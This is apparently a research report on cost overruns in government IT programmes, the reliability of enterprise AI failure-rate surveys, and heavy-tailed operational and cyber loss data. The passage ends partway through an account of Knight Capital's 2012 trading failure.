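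England's National Programme for IT in the NHS began in 2002 and was meant to give every patient an electronic record. In 2006 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, put its total cost at £12.4 billion. The government announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme, and in 2013 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported an expected cost of £9.8 billion. These figures give an overrun ratio of about 0.8, because hospitals received much less than the programme had promised. The £9.8 billion also left out some future costs, including those of a dispute with Fujitsu, one of the main suppliers.

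Before the government gave up on delivering detailed records to all hospitals, auditors already expected them to arrive four years late. The costly early decision was to sign ten-year regional contracts in 2003 and 2004, before doctors had agreed what they needed and before one of the main software products existed. Suppliers bore a larger share of the loss than in the other cases, and one of them, CSC, wrote off about $1.5 billion.

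Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, kept close to its budget but was one of the worst failures of the five. In 2009 the government approved C$310 million to build the system and centralise pay staff. In 2012 IBM, the supplier, estimated that building and installing the software would cost C$274 million, but only C$155 million had been budgeted for that work. Canada's Auditor General found in 2018 that the managers removed functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot instead of asking for more money.

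Phoenix went live in two steps in early 2016 and then paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing at all. In 2018 a Senate committee expected unplanned costs of C$2.2 billion by 2023. With the original budget, that comes to about eight times the approved amount, but almost all of the unplanned costs came after launch and so are not part of the overrun.

| Programme | First approved estimate | Later cost | Overrun ratio | Delay |
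|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham's Oracle system | £20 million | Over £130 million | At least 6.5 | 16 months, to a launch that failed |
| SAAQclic and CASA | C$375 million | C$620 million | 1.7, for less than planned | 3 years |
| Veterans Affairs health record | $16.1 billion | $37 billion or more, forecast | About 2.3, if the two cover the same work | At least 3 years |
| NHS National Programme | £12.4 billion | £9.8 billion | Not meaningful | Never completed |
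| Phoenix | C$310 million | Near budget at launch, then C$2.2 billion more | About 1 at launch | Months |

None of these ratios is extreme by the standards of the Oxford data, where the fitted curve puts 12% of projects that reach double their estimate above ten times it. However, VA's latest estimate for this one programme is $56.5 billion before adjusting for inflation, the same figure as the combined cost, in 2015 prices, of all 5,392 projects in the 2022 study. An organisation's largest programme can therefore determine its total loss even if it costs only two or three times its estimate.

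### How HealthCare.gov recovered

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, failed as soon as it opened on 1 October 2013. Only six people enrolled on the first day. GAO found that the government's commitments under the main contract had grown from $56 million in 2011 to more than $209 million by February 2014, about 3.7 times the original amount.

The site worked for most users within about two months. By the start of December it could handle 50,000 people at once, and about 8 million people had chosen a plan through the federal and state sites by the following April.

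The government first put one person, Jeffrey Zients, in charge of repairing HealthCare.gov. None of the dozens of companies that had worked on the site was responsible for making its parts work together, so the government gave that job to one of them, QSSI. Outside engineers joined the existing teams. They continuously measured response times and errors, fixed the faults that blocked the most users and postponed less urgent functions. In January 2014 the government announced that Accenture would replace the lead contractor, CGI.

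The team also had time, which payroll and licensing staff did not. People could apply until the end of March, including by telephone or on paper. Someone who failed to enrol in October could try again in December with little harm, but public servants who went unpaid could not wait two months for their salaries. The team also had the president's attention and as many engineers as it could use, which a city council could not expect.

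HealthCare.gov's recovery limited the deployment failure but not the cost overrun. The main contract still cost nearly four times its original value, which would put the project in the tail of a cost database with the other programmes.

### What the failures had in common

The managers of Phoenix, SAAQclic and Birmingham's Oracle system went live despite warnings that the systems were not ready. So did the managers of HealthCare.gov, which was later repaired, so a warning does not show whether a failure can be repaired. Warnings may not distinguish failures from successes either, because most large systems launch with known faults and inquiries do not examine the launches that go well despite them.

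VA's experience also suggests that passing tests does not ensure a system will work well in practice. In February 2021 GAO advised VA to postpone further installations until it had resolved all critical and high-severity faults found in testing. GAO later confirmed that the next sites had no such faults. VA still had to stop installations in 2023 because testing had not revealed the difficulties clinicians had in their daily work. GAO has asked for an independent assessment of the system in actual use, which VA had not planned as of August 2026.

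The cases differ most in what people could fall back on. The SAAQ replaced its old services all at once. The Canadian government had already removed about 1,200 pay staff from departments and hired fewer than half as many at a new centre, so few people could correct mistakes by hand. HealthCare.gov did not replace a service people already relied on. Most VA hospitals kept the old system, so managers could stop the installation with only six sites affected.

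VA has been able to pause, restart and revise its plans for eight years, partly because most of its hospitals do not yet depend on the new software. Until it finishes, it must pay to run both the old system and the new one. A gradual launch probably limits the damage from a deployment failure, but it does not prevent an overrun and may prolong one.

Heavy customisation has better support as a cause of overruns, because two stages of the CASA programme with the same customer and suppliers can be compared. The stage with few changes stayed roughly on budget, while the estimated cost of the stage with many changes quadrupled. The heavily customised stage was also larger and had poorly documented rules, so customisation cannot explain the whole difference. Gallant did not conclude that another type of software would have done better. In its contract documents, VA also blames "extensive site-specific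 customizations" for using up the original ceiling early.

These cases may explain why standard software did worse than bespoke software in the 1,355-project study. Birmingham and the SAAQ bought standard products and then altered them, so they paid for bespoke work after budgeting for something simpler. HealthCare.gov was largely custom-built, but engineers still repaired it quickly. Customisation seems to raise the cost of building a system without necessarily making it impossible to fix.

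Dependence on one supplier weakened the SAAQ in its 2020 dispute, because it feared that the suppliers would leave and had few other ways to finish the work. Being able to replace a company that performs badly matters more than the number of suppliers. The NHS programme divided England between several companies, but each region still depended on one of them. HealthCare.gov had dozens of contractors, and part of the repair was to put one in charge of coordinating their work. Replacing a company is harder under a ten-year contract that covers both building and running a system.

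Late reporting of problems, a common explanation for these failures, only partly explains the one in Quebec. The SAAQ's managers misled ministers and the legislature for years. The board of directors was less well informed about the tests before launch, but it generally received enough information about costs to do its job and still approved the programme's main decisions. In Canada's pay project, the managers had IBM's higher estimate four years before launch. Reporting problems earlier would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay, shrink or stop the programme.

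Nobody could conceal HealthCare.gov's failure after the first morning. That may have made recovery easier, because officials no longer had a good reason to defend the old plan. But with only one recovered case, it is impossible to tell whether the public failure, the time available, the new leadership or the extra engineers mattered most.

### What these records leave out

Auditors and judges investigated these programmes because they had gone wrong, so the cases can show how a loss grows but not how often projects with the same features fail. Estimating that rate would require examining successful projects just as closely, including some of the 26 that left the UK portfolio after meeting their objectives. If half of the successful projects also launched with known faults or depended on one supplier, these features would be poor warning signs.

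Governments also publish more than companies do. GAO must assess selected Defense Department IT programmes every year until March 2029, and its latest review covers 24. A private company can write off a failed system in a single line of its accounts. McKinsey's finding that private projects have a thinner tail may be correct, but the lack of famous private failures is not evidence for it.

Rebaselining also hides some overruns in public records. NISTA describes a red rating as natural for large programmes that are setting a new baseline. Their ratings can then improve even if the expected cost has not fallen. To calculate the full overrun, a reader has to find the original business case, which may predate the latest report by several years.

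Splitting a programme into parts also hides overruns. The SAAQ treated CASA as many small projects, so the government's reporting system never added up its total cost. From 2020, none of its parts appeared on the public dashboard of IT projects. A researcher using records from such a system would find several small projects, some on budget, and nothing to show that they belonged to one programme.

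### Audits of public AI projects

No public audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to give cost overruns or delays for a set of government AI projects. The closest is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), on how US agencies buy AI. Agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and GAO recommends that they collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Those lessons would be a first step towards the records needed for reference class forecasting if they included each project's approved estimate and final cost.

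Existing public reports are not designed to track AI projects separately. NISTA sorts projects into infrastructure, service transformation, military and IT, with no category for AI. An AI project that overran would probably be recorded as an IT or transformation project, or only as part of a larger programme's budget.

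## Surveys of enterprise AI rollouts

Most claims about how often AI projects fail come from surveys, because auditors have not compared planned and actual costs across a set of these projects. Research firms, consultancies and software companies run nearly all of the surveys, and most of these firms sell something to companies that worry about their projects failing. They ask managers how many AI projects stopped, spread through the company or made money, but they do not report how much each project's final cost differed from its estimate.

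### Stopped, scaled or profitable

The best-known abandonment rate comes from S&P Global, a company that sells market data and research. Its *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey, run in October and November 2024, had 1,006 respondents, all middle or senior staff in North America and Europe. Respondents whose organisations were using or testing AI estimated, on average, that their organisation had abandoned 46% of its proof-of-concept projects (small trials of whether an idea works).

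The survey answers behind the 42% describe late 2024, when most of the companies were still looking for ways to use AI agents. People often cite the 42% as a figure for 2025, as Sneider (2026) does in *The AI Kill Decision*, a guide for company executives.

The jump from 17% to 42% also exaggerates the change in abandonment rates, because it counts only the companies that abandoned more than half of their trials. If abandonment rates follow a bell curve across companies, an average of 46% with 42% of companies above 50% implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With the same spread, 17% of companies above 50% implies an average of about 31%. The typical company would then have gone from abandoning about three trials in ten to abandoning between four and five, a real increase but much less than a doubling.

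The share of companies with generative AI in production also rose between the two surveys, from 41% to 60%. A company that tests ten ideas and keeps four has a higher abandonment rate than one that tests a single idea and keeps it, but it ends up with more AI in use. S&P Global blames the rise in abandonment on the rush to adopt AI. Its data give this limited support, since companies that considered speed of delivery when choosing projects had about the same failure rates as those that did not.

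Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, asked about success instead. Between January and April 2026 it surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% of the organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted what Gartner calls an "AI-first approach". Gartner's announcement does not give the wording of the question. It also reports that "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives, but Gartner defines high performers partly by their habit of dropping or cutting back initiatives that do badly. Dropping failures tends to raise the success rate among the initiatives that remain.

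*Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises on AI, collects results from the large consultancies' surveys, which ask about profit. In McKinsey's survey of 1,993 people, published in November 2025, 39% attributed some effect on operating profit to AI. About 6% were "high performers", which attributed at least 5% of operating profit to it. The review also gives a McKinsey figure of 37%, "essentially unchanged from 2025", which probably comes from a 2026 survey. In September 2025 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) classed 5% of companies as "future-built" for AI and 60% as laggards. The future-built companies had 1.7 times the revenue growth of the laggards, but this does not show that AI caused the difference, because fast-growing companies also have more money to spend on AI.

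Other surveys count individual projects. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* cites the company's 2025 survey of chief executives, in which 16% of AI initiatives had reached the whole enterprise. In a survey by the research firm IDC for the computer maker Lenovo, companies in Asia and the Pacific judged fewer than 10% of their trials successful against goals set in advance. Deloitte found that 25% of business leaders had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. A pilot that has not reached production may still be running, so none of these figures is an abandonment rate.

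| Surveyor | What it sells | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Data and research | Companies that abandoned most of their AI trials | 42% |
| Gartner, early 2026 | Research and advice | Organisations that had scaled AI across business units or put AI first | 22% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Consulting | Respondents attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI | About 6% |
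| BCG, 2025 | Consulting | Companies it classed as "future-built" | 5% |
| IBM, 2025 | AI software and consulting | AI initiatives in use across the enterprise | 16% |

A company could do badly on several of these measures and still gain from AI. Suppose it stops 11 of 20 trials, deploys the other nine in one division and earns 2% more profit as a result. It has abandoned most of its trials, has not scaled AI across its business units and falls short of McKinsey's 5%.

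Some of the most quoted figures are forecasts. In July 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, and it later raised this to 50%, according to *Enterprise AI data brief*. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Forrester predicted that three in four companies that tried to build advanced agent systems on their own would fail. Articles often list these predictions beside survey results, though the predictions are not data on what happened to any project.

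### Where the 95% comes from

The most famous failure rate comes from a much smaller study, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Its four researchers belong to or work with Project NANDA, a group that started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives.

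The 95% comes from a chart showing how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of AI tool. One kind is built for a particular task or embedded in a company's systems, and the other is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The last row below is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Share of organisations that: | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
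| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |
| Succeeded, out of those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

Four-fifths of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, so most of the 95% said to have had no return had no pilot that could fail. Challapally and colleagues also use the 5% inconsistently, applying it to organisations in one sentence and to AI pilots in the next. The 95% figure does not count the success of the 40% of organisations that had implemented a general chatbot, because Challapally and colleagues think chatbots mainly make individuals more productive and do not change a company's profits.

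In the most detailed criticism, Rob Wiblin (2026), a presenter at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that the correct result is a success rate of one in four among companies that tried, and called the claim that 95% of pilots fail "100% wrong". He is right about the success rate, but the chart counts companies, not pilots, so it cannot show that the claim about pilots is wrong. If ten companies ran five pilots each and three of the companies had one success each, 30% of the companies would have succeeded but 94% of the pilots would have failed. The researchers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now in use at scale, so they may have had the numbers to calculate a pilot failure rate, but they did not publish one.

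The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Challapally and colleagues say the chart rests on individual interviews, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. If three of 52 randomly chosen organisations had succeeded, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's one in four is even less certain, because only about ten of the organisations had run a pilot. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. The organisations were not randomly chosen, so the real uncertainty is larger.

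The definition of success is also unclear. The text beside the chart defines a successful tool as one that users or executives said had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin considers this a very high bar because business software often takes years to produce a return. Six months is a short deadline, but the evidence required is weak, since one user's opinion could be enough.

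Six months is especially short for large companies. Challapally and colleagues found that companies with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer to go from a pilot to full implementation. Many of these companies' projects would therefore have failed the six-month test before they were fully implemented. The researchers acknowledge that the six-month period may understate success for complex systems.

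Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the chart. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built themselves. The overall rate for any mix of the two must be at least 33%, well above both 5% and 25%. The figures can all be right only if many deployed tools had no marked effect, or if the researchers counted different things in different places.

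The finding that outside partners do better also matches the researchers' interests. They conclude that business AI fails mainly because it does not learn or remember, recommend agent systems as the remedy, and name NANDA as part of the infrastructure for those systems. Wiblin reports that all four researchers were developing or selling such technology and did not disclose this in the study as a conflict of interest. The finding may still be right, but the researchers had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as success, so their interests could have influenced it.

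Few readers could check any of this when the figure spread in August 2025, because they had to request the study through an online form. According to Wiblin, the *Fortune* article that made the figure famous described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the actual counts. The story contributed to a fall in US technology shares.

Surveys much larger than the one behind the 95% figure support the view that few companies had earned large profits from AI by 2025. McKinsey put the share of successful companies at 6% and BCG put it at 5%, which is the best defence of the 95% figure. But more than a third of McKinsey's respondents attributed some profit to AI, so many companies outside its top 6% still gained something. The surveys' results are similar partly by coincidence, because each survey set its own threshold for success.

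### The 80% that RAND did not measure

The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects, is usually attributed to RAND, an American research institute. For its August 2024 report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, RAND interviewed 65 people between August and December 2023, 50 from industry and 15 from universities. According to IntuitionLabs' summary, 84% of interviewees named leadership problems as the main cause of failure.

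RAND quoted the 80% failure rate from other sources as background. Its interviews could not have produced the figure, because the researchers asked experienced people to explain failures and did not track how many projects in a set failed. ITPro correctly reported that RAND had cited the figure, but Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credited it to RAND's own research, as many later articles have done.

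Similar figures circulated before RAND's study. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. The article profiles Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises customers a benefit within 30 days or their money back. RAND's figure may come from surveys like these, which recorded business leaders' opinions before generative AI became widespread. The comparison with other IT projects is no more reliable, because the IT failure rate depends just as much on how failure is defined.

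A later version of the number is more precise but no more reliable. MyBusinessFuture, a German business site, reports that 80.3% of AI projects deliver no business value, and attributes this to a RAND analysis of 65 company AI initiatives. RAND's 65 were people, not initiatives. The percentage is also impossible for a group of 65, since 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%.

BlueAlly, an IT supplier, attributes a full breakdown to RAND. In it, companies abandoned 33.8% of projects before production, 28.4% went live but delivered no value, 18.1% delivered too little to justify their cost and 19.7% met their goals. The first three figures add up to the same 80.3%, but of the four, only 33.8% corresponds to a whole number out of 65.

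These percentages almost certainly come from Pertama Partners, an advisory firm. Sneider reproduces a table from the firm's 2026 collection of AI failure statistics, with shares of 34%, 28%, 18% and 20% for the same four groups. In another guide, Sneider (2026) cites Pertama for an analysis of more than 2,400 AI initiatives. Some vendors attribute that analysis to RAND, but the table of contents in RAND's report lists interview methods, findings, recommendations and two interview templates, and no collection of projects.

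The 2,400 initiatives may not be a single set of projects. Sneider notes that Pertama combines several sources and advises readers to check the underlying data. Until Pertama publishes a list of the projects or explains how it counted them, the breakdown is no better evidence than the 80% figure it seems to confirm.

### A high failure rate can go with a small loss

Even an accurate failure rate would not describe the tail of AI project costs. Suppose a company runs 100 pilots at $50,000 each and abandons 90 of them. Its failure rate is 90% and it has lost $4.5 million, but no pilot went over budget. Suppose it also approves a $10 million project to integrate AI with its main systems, and the project costs five times its estimate. The project goes live, so it counts as a success in an abandonment survey, but it costs $40 million more than planned.

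This company would save more by reducing the integration project's overrun by a tenth ($4 million) than by halving the number of abandoned pilots ($2.25 million at most), so a manager who concentrated on the 90% failure rate would be working on the smaller problem.

A company that runs a pilot with a fixed price and end date knows its maximum loss in advance. Challapally and colleagues describe a law firm that spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but one of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafting. If the firm stopped using the tool, it would lose the $50,000 and some staff time. An integration project has no such limit, because by the time its problems appear, other systems may already depend on it and stopping may cost more than continuing.

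Abandoning projects can reduce large losses. A company that tests ideas cheaply and stops the poor ones early will have a high abandonment rate, but fewer of its weak projects will receive large budgets. A very low rate may mean that managers keep funding projects that should have ended. The rise in the abandonment rate that S&P Global reported could therefore mean that companies wasted more money, or that they stopped poor projects sooner.

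Which of these is right depends on how much companies had spent when they stopped. If the 90 abandoned pilots had cost $4.2 million each, Sneider's figure for an abandoned AI project, the loss would be $378 million and abandonment would be by far the bigger problem.

### What the surveys contain about cost

Pertama's table is one of the few sources that give a typical cost for failed AI projects. Sneider presents the amounts as averages for large companies. The last column below shows the cost of each group's projects minus their value.

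| Outcome | Share of projects | Average cost | Average value | Average net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before production | 34% | $4.2 million | None | $4.2 million |
| Completed but failed | 28% | $6.8 million | $1.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Completed, value below cost | 18% | $8.4 million | $3.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Successful | 20% | $5.1 million | $14.7 million | Gain of $9.6 million |

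Sneider concludes that stopping a failing project early saves $2.6 million, the difference between the average costs of the first two groups. But the completed failures returned $1.9 million each, so they lost only $0.7 million more than the abandoned projects. The comparison also assumes that the two groups were alike when they started.

The amounts are doubtful. Sneider calls $4.2 million the median cost of an abandoned project in one place and the average in another. A few very expensive projects would raise the average far above the median, so it matters which one Pertama calculated. The total is also surprisingly high. At these averages, 2,400 projects would have cost about $14 billion, between a third and a half of the $30–40 billion that Challapally and colleagues give for all business investment in generative AI. Pertama's projects may include older kinds of AI, but an advisory firm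 would still need remarkable access to collect the costs of so many projects.

Even if the amounts are correct, they are not enough to study the tail. The table has no approved estimates, so nobody can calculate an overrun ratio from it. It also gives only one average for each group, which hides the extremes. About 816 of the 2,400 projects would be in the abandoned group. A single $1 billion project would add $1.2 million to that group's average, and a reader could not distinguish this from a modest increase in the cost of every project in the group.

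In a summary of its survey of companies' AI projects, S&P Global (2025) reported that projects performed worst on cost and that the results had declined since the previous year. Some 37% of respondents called cost a challenge in adopting generative AI. These answers suggest that disappointing costs are common, but S&P Global did not ask how large the overruns were. Like the UK government's red ratings, the answers therefore do not separate modest overruns from extreme ones.

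Gartner found that about 11% of organisations did not know what their function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025. The functions that did know had spent an average of 12% of their budgets on it, and 85% of their leaders planned to spend more in 2026. Companies that do not track their AI spending may also control it least. If so, any survey of AI overruns would miss some of the worst cases.

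Articles about AI spending often repeat the claim that 80% of companies miss their forecasts of AI infrastructure costs by more than 25%. The figure may come from Benchmarkit, a company that compares businesses' financial results. Even if it is accurate, it does not show how large the biggest overruns are. Suppose 100 companies each forecast $1 million. If 80 of them spend $1.3 million and the rest are on target, the total overspend is $24 million. If one of those 80 instead spends $50 million, the total overspend is about $73 million, but the share that missed by more than 25% is still 80%. The figure may also include companies that spent less than they forecast, in which case it measures forecasting error rather than overruns.

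### Bills that depend on use

AI projects have more costs that depend on usage than older software projects did. Suppliers of AI models often charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. S&P Global found that budget limits had risen from fourth place to joint first among the challenges companies reported with AI. It thought this was probably because software and hardware expenses become more visible when companies move from trials to wide use.

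A pilot can be a poor guide to the cost of running an AI system because several uncertain quantities multiply. Suppose an insurer expects a system to read a million claims a year, using 20,000 tokens for each, at $5 per million tokens. The expected bill is $100,000 a year. Three unexceptional errors could make it 12 times as large, or $1.2 million: the number of claims is twice the forecast, each claim takes three rounds of reading instead of one, and each round uses twice as many tokens because the files are longer than those in the pilot. An AI agent adds further uncertainty because it determines how many steps to take.

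Errors that multiply tend to produce a lognormal distribution, so usage-based bills could have large overrun ratios without following a power law. Buyers can also limit these bills more easily than construction costs. The charges build up daily, so a company that notices the problem in the first week can reduce use or set a spending cap, and the largest loss depends on how quickly someone notices.

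A bill can far exceed the plan without being a loss. If the insurer's million extra claims came from new customers, the bill would have doubled to $200,000 even with a perfect estimate of the cost per claim. The fair comparison is between the planned cost per claim, 10 cents, and the actual cost, 60 cents, which is six times as high. Reports of unexpectedly high bills rarely show how common such overruns are, because companies whose bills match their plans have no overrun to report.

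The databases of IT projects described earlier would miss most of this cost, because they only include costs up to the point when a system goes live. That may be reasonable for a payroll system, since the cost of running it is fairly predictable. But an AI system could be developed on budget and then cost several times that budget to run each year.

### What a usable record would need

No public dataset of estimated and actual costs for AI projects appears to exist. The surveys could not easily become one, because they lack the necessary questions. Challapally and colleagues published the questions they put to executives and users. These cover budgets, suppliers, barriers and returns, but not a project's estimated and actual costs.

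A usable record would have to start when a company approves a project. A record started at completion would depend on managers' memories and leave out many projects that stopped. Each entry would need the estimate at the final decision to invest, any contingency included in that estimate, and the work it was meant to cover. Later budgets should appear beside the original estimate without replacing it. If a project belongs to a larger programme, the record should name the programme, so that nobody can hide an overrun by dividing the programme into smaller projects.

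The actual cost would have to include work that AI budgets can easily omit, such as preparing data, changing older systems and checking the model's output. Usage charges need their own column, alongside the planned and actual volume of work, so that researchers can tell higher demand from a higher cost per task. For an abandoned project, the record should give the money spent and the expected cost of finishing it.

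A survey would need many projects as well as detailed data on each. In the 2022 Oxford data, 10.6% of IT projects cost more than double their estimates, and the tail exponent was 1.3. If AI projects were similar, estimating their exponent to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 170 projects in the tail, or about 1,600 in all. The survey would also need data on ordinary IT projects of similar size from the same companies. Without that comparison, a heavy tail among AI projects could reflect the kind of company that adopts AI early rather than the technology.

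Even a record of 200 projects would be useful. Researchers could not measure the exponent from it, but they could report how many projects exceeded 2, 5 and 10 times their estimates. If the Oxford pattern held, about 21 would reach at least twice their estimates, and two or three would exceed ten times. A company with 50 AI projects would have, on average, about five that reached at least twice their estimates and could easily have none that reached ten times, so it would need other companies' records to judge its largest risks.

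## Loss records for systems in operation

Project databases cover a system only until it goes live, but banks and insurers record what goes wrong afterwards. Their records suggest that operational losses have very heavy tails, often with tail exponents close to 1. The records mix software faults with fraud, theft and lawsuits, so they are only indirect evidence about software failures after launch.

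### Bank losses and the infinite mean

Banks use the term operational risk for losses from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, collected data on more than 47,000 of these losses from 89 banks. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, sorted them into eight business lines and fitted a tail to each. The tail exponents ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but Chen and Wang point out that only two were significantly below 1.

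Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova (2006), in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, started a debate about whether banks can base reserves on infinite-mean models. One problem they raised concerns diversification. Banks expect to save capital by pooling separate risks, because very bad years in different business lines rarely coincide. If n independent lines have the same power-law tail with exponent a, the reserve that covers all but the rarest losses is about n^(1/a) times the reserve for one line. With an exponent of 1.3, two lines need about 1.7 times as much as one. With an exponent of 0.8, they need about 2.4 times as much, which is more than two separate reserves combined, so pooling makes the bank's position worse.

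Another problem is that one loss could ruin the bank. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, answered that a bank cannot lose more than it is worth, so its true mean loss is finite. For a bank worth $10 billion, a loss of $15 billion has the same result as a loss of $10 billion. They convert each loss Y, which lies between a minimum L and the bank's value H, into

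Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y when Y is far below H, but grows without limit as Y approaches H. An analyst can therefore fit an ordinary power law to Z and convert the result back into a finite average for Y.

That average still depends on the upper limit, as the capped averages for IT overruns did, although a bank's owners at least know roughly where their limit is. But it limits only the owners' losses, so if a fault causes $15 billion of damage, others outside the bank bear the $5 billion above it. Cirillo and Taleb exclude such losses from their calculation.

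The data cannot settle the debate because, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes, nobody can be certain that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. The choice of curve still has large practical effects. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026), a study of losses in decentralised finance, cites earlier work on banks' internal models in which the estimate of an extreme yearly loss varied tenfold depending on the curve used.

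Software may also have little to do with the largest losses in this tail. The large losses that Cirillo and Taleb list include $6 billion at Société Générale and $1.4 billion at Daiwa from fraudulent trading, and $225 million at Bank of America from failures in systems integration.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) examined 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal records. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 records, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was about the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable while the number of incidents rose steeply.

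Much of this tail may come from differences in the size of organisations. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. Organisation sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1, so the largest possible breaches should have an exponent of about 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is close to the observed figure. A single organisation faces a more limited risk than the pooled data suggest, because it can lose only the records it holds. These exponents are not directly comparable with the 1.3 for IT overruns, which describes ratios.

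The number of records lost is also a poor measure of financial loss. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used financial losses from an operational-risk database, and Chen and Wang report its exponents as 0.6 to 0.7. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used two commercial databases, Advisen and SAS, and separated malicious incidents from negligent ones. The negligent incidents, which include system errors and accidental disclosure, are more relevant to deployment failures.

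| Database | Cause | Losses in the tail | Tail exponent for money | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen | Malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen | Negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS | Malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS | Negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases. Their evidence is strong for losses counted in records, where the exponents in a third database were 0.43 and 0.50, with intervals far below 1. It is weaker for losses measured in money, where three of the four intervals include 1. But all four of those exponents are clearly below 2, so an infinite variance is much better supported than an infinite mean.

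The financial data are also incomplete. Advisen had 111,253 incidents but a known financial loss for only 5,789, about 5%. SAS includes only losses above $100,000. Eling and colleagues looked for selection bias by comparing incidents before and after American states required companies to disclose breaches, and found no clear sign of it. They tested only for bias in which incidents become known, so their result cannot show that the 5% with a known loss are typical.

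The lognormal is again the alternative to the power law. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, an industry study that also used Advisen's data, found that ten years of losses "neatly fit a lognormal distribution" around a typical loss of about $200,000. This result is compatible with a power-law tail, because a lognormal can fit the great majority of incidents well and still be wrong about the few dozen largest.

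Researchers can use insurance claims to study faults and attacks that hit many organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Deductibles and policy limits hide the full losses, so the team measured each event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year. The tail exponent was 0.74, which makes an event ten times larger about 5.5 times rarer. A power law was plausible, and a lognormal fitted slightly but not significantly better.

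Henderson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, would occur once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion. The waiting time is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across refits to resampled data. Averaging waiting times also makes disasters look rarer than they are. If half the refits gave one event in 10 years and the other half one in 400, the average wait would be 205 years, but the average chance in any year would be about one in 20.

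Under the model, an event ten times the size of MOVEit should occur about every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues themselves count nine in 28 years. They reply that most of the losses came before 2005 and that the number of victims is only loosely related to the money lost. Both points are fair, but the second weakens their dollar estimate, which assumes that an event with 100 times as many victims costs 100 times as much.

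### Outages and shared components

No study appears to have fitted a tail to the money that organisations lose through service outages. The available records cover how often services fail and for how long. For example, *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects failure reports from users and operators of cloud services, websites and online games, and analyses the time between failures, repair times and severity. In *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021), a study of the three largest cloud providers, the longest failure lasted six hours.

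A failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, shows that a failure's duration is a poor substitute for its cost. Knight updated the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, and that server still contained the function. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the old function sent orders continuously, because the check that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started the old function there too.

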